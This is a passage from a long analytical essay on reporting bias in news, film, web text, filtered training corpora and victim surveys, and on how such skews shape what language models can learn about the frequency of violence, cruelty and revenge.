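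Some questions need a more accurate weight than others. Applying Isch's figure of 100 to the *New York Times* in 2023 would give an estimate of one homicide for every seven deaths from heart disease. That is more than four times the true ratio, but it correctly puts heart disease well ahead. The same weight could not show whether homicides had risen by a fifth since the previous year. Homicide is also an unusually favourable case, because officials record nearly every one. Officials keep no such record of acts of revenge, so a weight for revenge would have to come from another source.

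### Other readers, other kinds of text

Newspapers don't try to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people each one kills. Our World in Data points out that heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so a paper that covered deaths proportionally would run the same headline each morning and soon lose its readers. Readers who know this can allow for it when they judge how common a cause of death is.

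Many readers apparently do not judge how common a cause of death is by how often it appears in the news. Pachur reanalysed three studies, from the United States, Germany and Switzerland, in which people estimated how many deaths various causes produce each year. In all three, the media over-represented dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the American study, from 1978. The pooled data gave evidence that people's estimates were not skewed in this way, and further analysis suggested that people base their estimates on deaths among those they know rather than deaths in the news.

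The samples were small, with 45 to 85 people each, and Pachur compared rankings, which can miss finer distortions. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that people's expectations about retaliation come mainly from news and fiction, since people also see how their friends and relatives respond to being wronged. People may be worse at judging trends than at judging how common something is. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said crime had risen since the year before, although it fell a lot over the whole period. A language model has no friends or relatives to draw on, so it has to learn from its training corpus both how common such behavior is and how that changes over time.

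That corpus contains more than news, and other genres can be far more skewed. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compared American deaths in 2021 with a fan-written database of film deaths. Films over-represented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents, and under-represented heart disease. On screen, deaths outside the leading causes, including murders, outnumbered deaths from heart disease by more than 800 to one. In the American statistics, the two groups were almost the same size.

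Beauregard and colleagues did not count murders separately. If even half of those other film deaths were killings, films would show over 400 killings for every heart death, compared with one killing for every 30 heart deaths in real life. Films would then over-represent killing relative to heart disease by a factor of about 12,000, compared with about 450 in the *New York Times*, and most of the film deaths are invented. A correction measured on newspapers would therefore leave most of the skew in a collection of film plots. The right correction for a mixed corpus would depend on its proportions of newspapers and film plots.

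## Violence and abuse that are seldom written down

American officials record almost every homicide, and newspapers cover the subject heavily. Much other violence leaves little or no text. A soldier may shoot a farmer in a valley that no reporter visits, and a man may hit his wife for twenty years without anyone calling the police. Text can therefore understate how much cruelty there is, even when a large share of the text is about violence.

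### Attacks that reached the news

To find out which attacks the news leaves out, researchers need a list that journalists didn't make, and armies sometimes keep one. *The role of media in asymmetric warfare* uses an American military dataset of about 75,000 records from Afghanistan from 2004 to 2009, though these cover anything of military importance, not only attacks.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, used a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan to check which ones had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with cellphone coverage were more likely to appear, presumably because witnesses there could phone someone. As a result, the news-based data falsely linked phone coverage to more insurgent violence, as if phones helped insurgents to organise, while the military data showed no such link.

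Weidmann also assumed that the news would report an attack that killed twenty people whether or not there was phone coverage nearby. If phones appear to increase violence because attacks in places without coverage go unreported, the apparent effect should shrink among deadlier attacks. It did shrink in data from Hollenbach and Pierskalla's earlier study of phones and violence in Africa. They replied with updated data in which the effect grew with the number of deaths, the opposite of what reporting bias would produce, so the African case is unsettled. The Afghan result doesn't depend on this test, because the military data there include the attacks missing from news reports.

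Reporters do not seem to have exaggerated the attacks that did reach the news. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann compared military and news accounts of 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009. The casualty figures matched in about half the cases, and in the rest the news figures were not systematically higher. Locations were less reliable, as only about half of those based on news reports were within 15 km of the true location, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas.

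Coverage also varies greatly between wars. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, divided the number of English-language news articles about conflict in each of 22 countries by the number of events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. Between January 2020 and February 2026, there were 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar, 1.02 in South Sudan, 4.21 in Ukraine and 63.9 in Israel. These ratios roughly measure how heavily English-language news reports each country's conflict, and the highest is 224 times the lowest.

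The Israeli figure may be too high. Palestine has a separate entry, so an article about the war in Gaza could count under Israel while the events it describes count under Palestine. Even leaving Israel aside, Ukraine's ratio is about 15 times Myanmar's. Nemkova argues that the true gaps are probably wider, because ACLED's researchers rely partly on news reports and so record too few events where the media have little access. ACLED says that adding three sources for Haiti raised the number of events recorded there by about 5%, so the count does depend on what its researchers read. Some gaps between databases only reflect different definitions, though. *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg, 2025) points out that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program covers three specific types of lethal organised violence. A killing may therefore be missing from its data because it was of another type.

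### Estimating what no list contains

Where no army keeps a log, researchers can compare incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from all of them. This method is called multiple systems estimation, or capture–recapture.

Suppose that a human rights group has the names of 200 people killed in a city, a hospital has the names of 150, and 60 names are on both lists. The group's list includes 60 of the hospital's 150 names, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all the people killed, there were 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 of them. In general,

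Estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both lists

The two lists together contain 290 different names, so about 210 people are on neither.

The step from 40% of the hospital's names to 40% of all the dead assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a person on one list is no more or less likely than anyone else to be on the other. The assumption fails if both lists favour the same dramatic events. A bomb in a market brings ambulances and human rights workers, while a man shot in his kitchen at night may get neither. Here is a made-up city in which that happens:

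| | Public killings | Hidden killings | All killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 225 | 900 | 1,125 |
| On the group's list | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| On the hospital's list | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| On both lists | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Estimate from the formula | 225 | 900 | 500 |

The lists are as long as before and share as many names, so the formula still gives 500, which is less than half the true number. The lists overlap a lot because both concentrate on public killings, and anyone using the formula would take that overlap as a sign that the lists were fairly complete.

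Applying the formula to public and hidden killings separately gives the right answers. Researchers can therefore reduce the error by dividing the dead into groups whose members had similar chances of being listed, if they know what affects those chances and have enough names in each group. The estimate will still leave out anyone who could never be on any list, which may include people who disappeared in custody.

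Mistakes in matching names usually raise the estimate. If 20 of the 60 shared names are spelled differently on the two lists and nobody notices, the counted overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, a study in Sierra Leone, adjusts for this because spellings and reported ages varied so much.

Iraq provides a real example of two lists that both favour large events. Iraq Body Count, a record of violent deaths, draws heavily on the media. *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, by the human rights data group HRDAG, cites a comparison with the American military log in which larger events were much more likely to be in both. HRDAG says that everyone in the debate accepts that Iraq Body Count favours large events, but they disagree about how much. The comparison suggests that military logs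 may miss small events too.

With three lists, researchers can relax the assumption that the lists are independent. Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025) did this in *War-time mortality in Sudan*, which covers Khartoum State in the first 14 months of the war that began in April 2023. They collected names of the dead from a public online survey, a survey shared through private networks, and obituaries on about 150 social media pages. Each death falls into one of eight groups, depending on which of the lists, if any, it appears on. The researchers counted seven of these groups and estimated the eighth, the deaths on none of the lists. Their models allowed for being on one list to affect the chance of being on another, and they averaged the models, giving more weight to the likelier ones. They also accounted for how many times each person had been listed, as a rough sign of how well known or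 well connected that person was.

Dahab and colleagues had records of 1,367 people in Khartoum State who had died of intentional injuries, and estimated the true number at 26,024. By that estimate, about 95% of these deaths were on none of their three lists. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12,571 to 58,704. The central estimate for the capital region alone exceeds ACLED's total of 20,178 deaths for the same period, but the bottom of the interval does not. ACLED may also have counted some of the people missing from the three lists without naming them.

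*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 64,260 people died from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, and concludes that the Palestinian health ministry missed 41% of these deaths. The estimate is based on hospital lists, an online survey and social media obituaries, but the first two both came from the ministry.

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* and used a household survey instead. Around New Year 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked who had been living together on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to each person. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. After adjusting the sample to match the pre-war population, they estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with a 95% interval from 63,600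 to 86,800. The ministry's figure was 49,090, about a third lower.

The survey also had weaknesses. Interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so people who had fled those places had to stand in for those who had stayed, and a household with no survivors had nobody to interview. But the lists had different weaknesses, so the large undercount found by both methods is better evidence than either result would be alone. Even in one of the most heavily reported wars, official records missed a large share of the violent deaths.

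### Asking people what happened to them

A survey can find what records miss because researchers choose whom to ask before they know what has happened to anyone, so people with dramatic stories are no more likely to be included than people with dull or embarrassing ones. The interviewer asks everyone the same questions, so nobody has to decide that an event is worth writing down. Confidentiality also makes it easier for victims to mention things they would not tell the police or a neighbour.

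The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of Americans aged 12 or over about crimes they experienced in the previous six months. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that there were 6.7 million violent victimizations in 2024, or 23.3 per 1,000 people. This includes threats and attempts, and an attack on two people counts twice. The police learned of 48% of these victimizations. They learned of 73% of robberies and 69% of aggravated assaults, but only 40% of simple assaults, which are the less serious kind, and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. When the victim was between 12 and 17, they learned of 22%.

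Some victims say they don't go to the police because they fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others expect no help, or consider the matter private or too trivial. In the survey, 61% of violence between partners was reported to the police, which is above the average even though these reasons would seem to apply especially to partners. Perhaps people really do report it more often. But victims who hide a partner's violence from the police may also hide it from interviewers, particularly when the partner is in the next room, and this would make the share look higher than it is.

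The figures for particular crimes are also unstable. The share of rapes and sexual assaults reported to the police fell from 46% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, while the share of robberies rose from 42% to 73%. The 2024 figures come from only half the usual sample, because the other half answered a new questionnaire. The overall share is safer to rely on because it changed less, from 45% to 48%.

The new questionnaire produced considerably higher estimates of violence than the old one. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 8.2 million violent victimizations for 2024 with the new questionnaire and 6.7 million with the old one. For rapes and sexual assaults, the estimates are 910,530 and 560,890. Some of the difference may be sampling error, but it can't be a change in crime, since both halves of the sample were asked about the same period. With the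 new questionnaire, the estimate for 2025 is 7.5 million violent victimizations. Only 53% of eligible households took part that year, and if victims were less willing than others to answer, the estimate will be too low.

The survey excludes homicide, because the victims can't answer, and leaves out children under 12 and people in prisons and other institutions. The main American source on hidden violence therefore misses many of the people most exposed to cruelty, such as a toddler with a violent parent or a prisoner in an unheated cell.

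The broadest figures on partner violence come from the World Health Organization (WHO). Its *Violence against Women Prevalence Estimates 2023* (2025) puts the number of women aged 15 and over who have ever suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner at 682 million. For 316 million of them, this happened within the past 12 months. That is 11% of women, according to The Star's *Violence against women remains stubbornly high, WHO warns in new report* (2025). Surveys of partner violence usually ask about specific acts, such as slapping or choking, because many victims would not call their own marriage abusive or consider a slap a crime.

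The 11% is a share of women, while the American survey counts incidents by partners, 2.7 per 1,000 people of both sexes, so the two figures cannot show whether partner violence is rarer in the United States than elsewhere. Even the WHO's national figures are hard to compare with each other, because countries measure sexual violence in different ways, as a WHO researcher says in Health Policy Watch's *840 million women have faced violence during their lifetime, WHO estimates*. Some victims also tell nobody. The WHO fact sheet *Violence against women* reports that 8% of women have suffered sexual violence from someone other than a partner, but adds that the true figure is probably much higher.

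Victim surveys measure harm better than motive. A woman can report that her husband beat her, but she may not know whether he was taking revenge for something. Researchers who want to measure revenge have to ask about the motive as well as the act.

### A large share of the text, a small share of the acts

Our World in Data counted 6,469 *New York Times* articles as homicide coverage in 2023, or 42% of the paper's articles on the fifteen causes of death. Some of them may have been about attacks that killed nobody. The crime survey estimates 6.4 million violent victimizations that year, not counting homicides. Even if each article had been about a different American victim, the paper would have covered about one victim in 1,000.

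Violence therefore makes up a far larger share of the articles than of American deaths, but the articles mention far fewer attacks than actually happen. A training corpus that includes local news, court judgments and posts by victims will mention a larger proportion of attacks. But millions of victims a year do not even tell the police, and most simple assaults are unlikely to interest anyone who wasn't there.

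The same distinction may explain an odd result in Nemkova's study. Two older language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, predicted whether deaths from conflict in a given country would rise sharply in a given month. For the seven countries with the least coverage per event, Llama predicted a sharp rise in all 210 test cases, although one occurred in only 53. For the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted one. These errors are the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of reports simply made a country look peaceful. The little English text about South Sudan or the Central African Republic may be mostly about fighting. A model's training text would then cover few of the attacks there and even less of ordinary life.

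Sabotage, exclusion and bullying may have lower reporting weights than any of the violence described so far. Someone who deletes a colleague's file or leaves him off an invitation often relies on not being noticed. The colleague may blame the computer or never learn of the party. Then only the person who did it could write about it, and they have good reason not to. A victim survey would also miss it, and so would multiple systems estimation, because an act that nobody recognises as harm will not be on anyone's list.

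Victims usually notice bullying, but it consists of many small acts, which are rarely written down one by one. A boy's classmates may mock him on each of 190 school days, and the only record may be one letter from his mother. His school may also publish an anti-bullying policy, and a newspaper may run a column on the subject. The word "bullying" can therefore be common in text that describes hardly any of the bullying that happens.

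Covert harm is also a convenient form of revenge because it is unlikely to provoke retaliation or get the avenger fired. If many people choose it for that reason, the stabbings and arson attacks in the news are a poor sample of what people do to get even. Researchers cannot tell how poor the sample is from text or victims alone, and would have to ask avengers what they did and persuade them to admit it.

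## Violent pages and positive words in web text

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that collects pages from the public web. Engineers usually remove junk and duplicates from this text before training. C4 and FineWeb are two widely used cleaned versions.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, took a million pages from each of the three and had GPT-4o sort them. They call a page toxic if it promotes harm, for example by endorsing terrorism. A page is topical if it discusses harm without promoting it, as an encyclopedia's history of American riots does, and safe if it does neither. Across the three, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. These figures cover five kinds of harm, including sexual content, which made up more than half of the toxic total in Common Crawl. The figures for hate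 and violence are much lower.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote hate or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discuss hate or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Promote any of the five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Discuss any of the five harms | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by six to one in Common Crawl and by about twelve to one in FineWeb. A model trained on these corpora can therefore learn about violence mostly from people describing it, and what it can learn depends on which violence they choose to describe.

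Pages that discuss hate or violence make up about 3.5% of FineWeb but only about 1.2% of Common Crawl, even though FineWeb is the cleaner corpus. Mendu and colleagues explain that cleaning removes many shopping sites, so news, law and health make up more of what remains. If a filter deleted two thirds of Common Crawl's pages but kept all those that discuss hate or violence, their share would rise to about 3.5%.

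### Errors on rare pages

To check GPT-4o's labels, two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand. When GPT-4o labelled a page as promoting hate or violence, it was right 73% of the time (its precision), and it found 61% of the pages the specialists had put in that category (its recall). For sexual content, the figures were 89% and 87%. On a score that combines the two measures, hate and violence tied with ideological harm, such as misinformation, for the lowest of the five categories.

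Mendu and colleagues blame pages that merely report an incident. A journalist who quotes a hateful speech at length uses much the same words as someone who agrees with it. They differ in intent, which may show in only a sentence or two.

The precision of 73% does not carry over to the three million pages, because precision depends on how common the target is. Mendu and colleagues chose the test pages so that every kind of harm was well represented. As a result, 43 of the 491, or about 9%, promoted hate or violence. From the precision and recall, GPT-4o must have found about 26 of these and wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 448 pages, or 2.2%. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on a million web pages, 3,000 of which really did promote hate or violence:

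- Correctly flagged: 61% of 3,000 = 1,830
- Wrongly flagged: 2.2% of 997,000 = about 21,900
- Precision: 1,830 ÷ 23,730 = about 8%

The labeller is no worse than before, but it now has far more harmless pages on which to make mistakes.

The real precision is probably higher. A labeller with these error rates would flag 2.4% of all pages, but GPT-4o flagged only 0.2% to 0.3%. Most web pages, such as advertisements, are easy to label, whereas the test set contained many pages that an earlier search had picked out as possibly harmful. But if GPT-4o mislabelled even one in twenty of the FineWeb pages that discuss hate or violence, such as news reports, those mistakes would make up more than half of the pages it flagged as promoting hate or violence. It also misses some pages that do promote violence, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.3%. Even with errors of this size, far more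 pages would discuss violence than promote it.

Definitions can change the figures even more. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier audit by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages. That is ten to thirty times Mendu and colleagues' 0.2%. A long discussion thread can contain one hateful comment without the thread as a whole promoting hatred. Mendu and colleagues also object that the earlier audit relied on keywords, which cannot distinguish a slur from a complaint about one.

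### Crime, news and kettles

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned Common Crawl text, harmful or not, into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. They used a large language model to label 80,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to label the rest. The two models gave the same label to more than 90% of the test pages on which the large model was fairly confident.

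Crime and law made up 3.1% of the text, less than sports and fitness (7.3%) or home and hobbies (5.9%). The 3.1% doesn't measure how much of the text is about violence, because each page gets only one topic. Wettig and colleagues put geopolitics and protests under politics, so an article about a massacre may well count as politics, and a post about a feud between two sisters would probably count as social life. Crime and law also includes many pages about law that don't involve violence.

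Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the text, followed by product pages at 11.5%. News articles made up 9.0% and creative writing 1.9%. A reporting weight measured on newspapers therefore applies directly to less than a tenth of this corpus. Bloggers have no editor looking for a lead story, and many write about their own lives, so they may report quarrels that would never reach a newspaper. They may also leave out their own worst behaviour.

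### Mostly positive words

Counts of individual words make web text look friendlier still. In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, named after the cheerful heroine of a children's novel. *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* (Jacobs, Herrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the claim that people everywhere use positive words more often, more easily and in more varied ways than negative ones. Boucher and Osgood's example was a seven-year-old who knows both "pretty" and "ugly" but says "pretty" much more often.

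Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four collections of text. They paid people to rate how happy each word made them feel, from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, and collected 50 ratings per word. The average rating was above 5 for 78.8% of the words from Google Books, 78.4% of those from the *New York Times*, 72.0% of those from Twitter and 64.1% of those from song lyrics.

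The percentages count each distinct word once, so "murder" is one negative word whether the *New York Times* prints it ten times or ten thousand. A word rated 5.1 also counts as positive, just like one rated 8.5. This makes the *New York Times* result less surprising for a paper that in 2023 published about 15 articles on homicide for each one on heart disease. The words came from its issues of 1987 to 2007.

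Kloumann and colleagues found no sign that negative words were used much more often than positive ones, which could have made text mostly negative even with a mostly positive vocabulary. Ratings hardly depended on how common a word was, and where there was a trend, the more common words were slightly more positive.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the method to 24 text collections in ten languages, including web crawls in Spanish, Portuguese, French and German. The median word scored above neutral in every collection.

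Rozin, Berman and Royzman (2010) compared twenty languages. According to a digest in The Psychologist, they believe that biases in the use of positive and negative words are responses to "asymmetries in the world". On this account, positive words are common because positive events are common, so the tone of text would reflect how often such events happen rather than show reporting bias.

This may be partly right, since most people's days contain more small pleasures than disasters. But testing it would require counting good and bad events independently of what people write. Writers may also use positive words to be polite, and many have something to sell. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, product pages contain more text than news articles. The evidence on frequency was also thin. Kloumann and colleagues point out that Rozin's team compared how often people used the words in only seven pairs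 of opposites.

Rozin, Berman and Royzman also found that words such as "murderer" and "accident" nearly always lacked a positive opposite in the twenty languages. This finding looks more like reporting bias. People seldom need a word for someone who hasn't committed murder, because it would describe almost everyone they know.

### Words, pages and events

A violent story can easily contain many positive words. A made-up news item might begin: "The happy couple were cutting the cake at their beautiful beach wedding when the bride's former husband shot the groom." Someone rating the words would rate "happy", "cake", "beautiful", "beach" and "wedding" as positive and "shot" as negative. Someone auditing web pages would record one page that discusses violence, and someone counting events would record one shooting, probably in revenge.

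Readers don't judge a sentence by averaging the ratings of its words. Jacobs and colleagues cite experiments in which the ratings of individual words explained 30% to 60% of the variation in how people rated whole sentences. In short sentences such as "The grandpa is lonely", the negative adjective mostly determined how people judged the sentence.

Their own study analysed 372 English children's books and 500 German ones. The English books averaged 2.3 positive words for every negative one in a sentence, and only one of them, Beatrix Potter's *The Story of Miss Moppet*, was negative overall. Yet the words in the English books were on average closer in meaning to "fear" than to "happiness". The German books averaged 1.5 positive words for every negative one, and about 30% of them were negative overall.

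Dodds and colleagues state that a positive vocabulary does not make every text positive. They tracked the tone of three long novels all the way through. Two are stories of revenge, on a whale in *Moby-Dick* and on the men who had the hero imprisoned in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. *Moby-Dick* becomes darker towards the end, partly because words like "missing", "shot", "die" and "evil" become more common, while *The Count of Monte Cristo* becomes more positive. The tone scores reflect how the plots turn out, but they don't show what the captain or the count wants.

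The positivity of words is good evidence that web text is not mainly hostile. It is weak evidence on whether text exaggerates how often people take revenge after a wrong, because the wrongs people let pass produce hardly any words, positive or negative. In the made-up town whose residents let a million insults pass, doubling the number of compliments in the local paper would make the text friendlier but would not add any mention of those insults.

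### What novels add

Novels add mentions of revenge with no real events behind them. They may also supply a large share of the clear cases, because revenge and spite depend on motive, and a novelist can state a motive that a reporter would often have to guess. In *Empath*, Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) chose amateur fiction over general web text to build word lists about emotions, because web text has too little about inner states such as remorse.

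Fiction is right about some things, though. In *Augur*, Fast, McGrath and colleagues (2016) analysed 600,000 amateur stories from the website Wattpad to find out what characters do around everyday objects. For each of 100 objects, they took the ten activities that the stories linked to it most closely. They then asked five online workers to imagine a random person near the object 100 times and estimate how often the person would do each activity. For 84% of the activities, the share in the stories was within four percentage points of the workers' average.

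If both figures describe the same activities, the errors for the other 16% must have averaged more than 50 points, because the average error for all the activities was about 12.5 points. The largest group of errors came from bland verbs. Characters "look" at clocks, whereas the workers expected people to "check the time". A smaller group came from drama. Cats in the stories mostly hiss, and when a character gets a call and curses, Augur predicts throwing the phone as the most likely next act, ahead of ignoring the call or answering it.

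Fast and colleagues suggest that fiction departs from life more in its plots than in its small actions. A character may be more likely than a real person to stand trial for murder, but once in court will behave much as a real defendant would. If so, fiction could be a fair guide to how people pour coffee, but not to how often they take revenge, because revenge is a common part of plots. The study directly supports only the claim about small actions, because it did not count plots. It also compared the stories with people's estimates, not with observed behaviour.

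Fiction makes up at most 1.9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues analysed, counting all creative writing as fiction. But developers have also trained models on whole books. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation in *The Atlantic* which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels. They then hid words in passages from other novels and had both versions predict them. The Wikipedia version was right 54% of the time and the mixed version 66%.

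Roland and So next ranked the passages by how much the novels had improved BERT's predictions and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. All of these passages had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. Roland and So describe them as "charged by conflict" or by its relief. The conflict need not be hostile. In one passage, a man at the hospital bed of the woman he loves clenches his jaw because he wants to argue, then gives in and offers to bring her dinner.

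These fifty passages were not a random sample of the novels, so they cannot show how much conflict novels contain on average. They do suggest that what BERT learned from fiction but not from Wikipedia was largely about people dealing with each other when a lot is at stake. A corpus with more novels will contain more such scenes, however common they are in real life.

### Copies and filters

The raw crawl that Wettig and colleagues started from contained about 1.6 trillion tokens. Removing junk and duplicates left 200 billion, or one eighth.

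Removing duplicates should reduce reporting bias somewhat, because websites are more likely to copy dramatic stories than dull ones. In the made-up town, each revenge attack that anyone wrote about got 30 mentions. If 20 of those were copies of one news agency report, keeping one copy would leave 11, and the town's ten reported attacks would have 110 mentions instead of 300. The insults that people let pass got one mention each, so all of those mentions would remain. But a program that looks for duplicates will miss many accounts that a second journalist has rewritten, and journalists often rewrite reports of famous crimes.

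Developers often also keep only the pages that a quality filter scores highly. Wettig and colleagues compared two such filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours pages that a language model would rate as educational, and the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters change the mix of pages in the corpus, though neither was designed to change how much violence it contains.

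| Share of text | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The DCLM filter nearly triples the share of creative writing and more than halves the share of news. It also increases the share of comment sections, where a small number of users may write much of the hostility. The FineWeb-Edu filter cuts crime and law by almost a third, but it cuts social life by almost three quarters, and that category covers family, friends and relationships, where people are most likely to mention a quarrel that came to nothing.

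Suppose, using invented rates, that news articles mention revenge 40 times per million words, creative writing 200 times and everything else 5 times. The unfiltered text would then have about 12 mentions per million words, the FineWeb-Edu selection about 10 and the DCLM selection about 17. One developer's corpus could therefore mention revenge 70% more often than another's, even though both started from the same crawl and the people who wrote the pages behaved in exactly the same way.

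This calculation assumes that a filter picks typical pages of each format, which may be wrong. A filter for educational value might keep a short story that teachers assign and drop one about a gang war. An accurate reporting weight for revenge would have to come from the final corpus a model learns from, not from the web in general.

### No category for revenge

Mendu and colleagues sort pages by five kinds of harm, and Wettig and colleagues by 24 topics and 24 formats. None of these categories is revenge or spite, so neither audit counts them, and an act of revenge could get almost any label. An account of a stabbing after an insult would probably be labelled violence in the first audit and crime in the second. A post by someone who left her cousin off a guest list to get back at him would probably be labelled safe in the first and social life in the second.

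One passage in Mendu and colleagues' data advises the reader to text a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, and then sit back. The passage is labelled only as toxic, but it could be advice on revenge or on spite, depending on what the man has done and what the sender stands to lose.

The audits cover cruelty slightly better, because pages that promote violence or harassment often promote cruelty too. But they have no label for a page about a parent who ignores a hungry child, unless it falls under one of the other harms.

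Researchers can now search whole corpora for such material. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built an index of 1.5 terabytes of training text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. It returns results for most searches within milliseconds, along with the words around each match. Anyone with access could look up *Rache* or *vengeance* and count how often each appears. They would still have to separate real acts from films, threats and metaphors, and the search would miss accounts of revenge that never use the word, such as the report of the beach wedding.

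## Revenge and punishment in Dutch surveys and diaries

Most crime statistics leave out the offender's motive, as *Revenge in Couple Relationships and Their Relation to the Dark Triad* notes, and they miss revenge that isn't a crime, such as refusing to speak to a sister. The best evidence, much of it Dutch, comes from asking people whether they have ever taken revenge or how they responded to a wrong earlier that day.

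### One person in four

*Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations* (Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,767 people aged 16 to 89 from a representative Dutch panel. Of these, 597 said they had never felt vengeful. Among the other 1,170 people, 440 (37.6%) said they had taken revenge at least once in their lives. They make up about 25% of the whole sample.

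Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues worried that people would be too quick to say they had never felt vengeful. For *Situational Precursors of Revenge*, they therefore told panel members the topic a month ahead and asked them to think of times when they had. But the questionnaire ended at once for anyone who denied ever feeling vengeful, and these people still got the full payment, so some may have denied it to finish early.

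The Dutch word for revenge, *wraak*, may also have discouraged people from reporting acts of revenge. It sounds bad, and the survey had no milder word because the Dutch for "getting back at" someone refers to harmless pranks. For example, a man who ignored his brother for a month after an insult might not call it *wraak*.

A second survey of the same panel produced a much lower figure. In February 2013 the researchers asked members who had not received the announcement whether they had once taken revenge and could describe it. Only 424 of 3,392 (12.5%) said yes, according to *Additional Measurement March 2013* (Elshout, 2013). These members had not had a month to search their memories, and the question required them to be able to describe the revenge as well as recall it. In the main survey, the researchers asked 225 of the avengers for their story, and only 139 (62%) gave a usable one. Some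 of the others left the box empty, called the matter too private, or wrote only that they had taken revenge. Some described an occasion when they had not taken revenge. If 62% of all 440 avengers could have given a usable story, they would make up about 15% of the sample, close to the 12.5% in the second survey.

More than a third of the people who had admitted to revenge gave no usable account of it, even though the researchers were paying them to describe it, so the survey itself contains a small case of reporting bias.

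People remember being victims of revenge more often than they admit to taking it. In a pilot study, 152 of 200 online workers (76%) could recall someone taking revenge on them. The workers were not a representative sample, one avenger can have several victims, and a victim may mistake carelessness for revenge. Still, avengers have a reason to keep quiet that victims lack, so the true share of people who have taken revenge may well be above 25%.

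### What the avengers did

The 139 usable stories contained 174 wrongs and 172 acts of revenge that the researchers could classify.

| | Share of the wrongs | Share of the revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring, rejecting or breaking off contact | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Reporting to an authority, such as a boss or the police | – | 13.4% |
| Violence | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Arguing, yelling or name-calling | 6.9% | 12.8% |
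| Harming a reputation, for example by gossip | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Annoying the other person | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Belittling, bullying or humiliating | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Sabotage, such as trying to get someone fired | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Damaging or stealing property | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| Lying, infidelity or breaking a promise | 13.8% | 0% |

Much of this is mild, and some of it might not look like revenge to an outsider. Most people would advise reporting a thief to the police, and someone who stops seeing a friend after a betrayal may just want to avoid being betrayed again.

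About one act in eight was violent, which is more than one might expect. This share may be too high because people were asked to choose a situation they could remember well, and a fist fight is easier to remember than a week of silence. It may also be too low because some people found their story too private to tell, and those stories may have involved something worse than silence. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

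Only 14.4% of the avengers acted within a minute, while 48.2% waited a week or more. Among the 90 people who described exactly one wrong and one act of revenge, only 25 retaliated in kind. The delay and the difference between the wrong and the response make revenge hard for others to recognise. If a manager humiliates an employee in March and she reports him in April for falsifying his expenses, her colleagues may see only an honest report.

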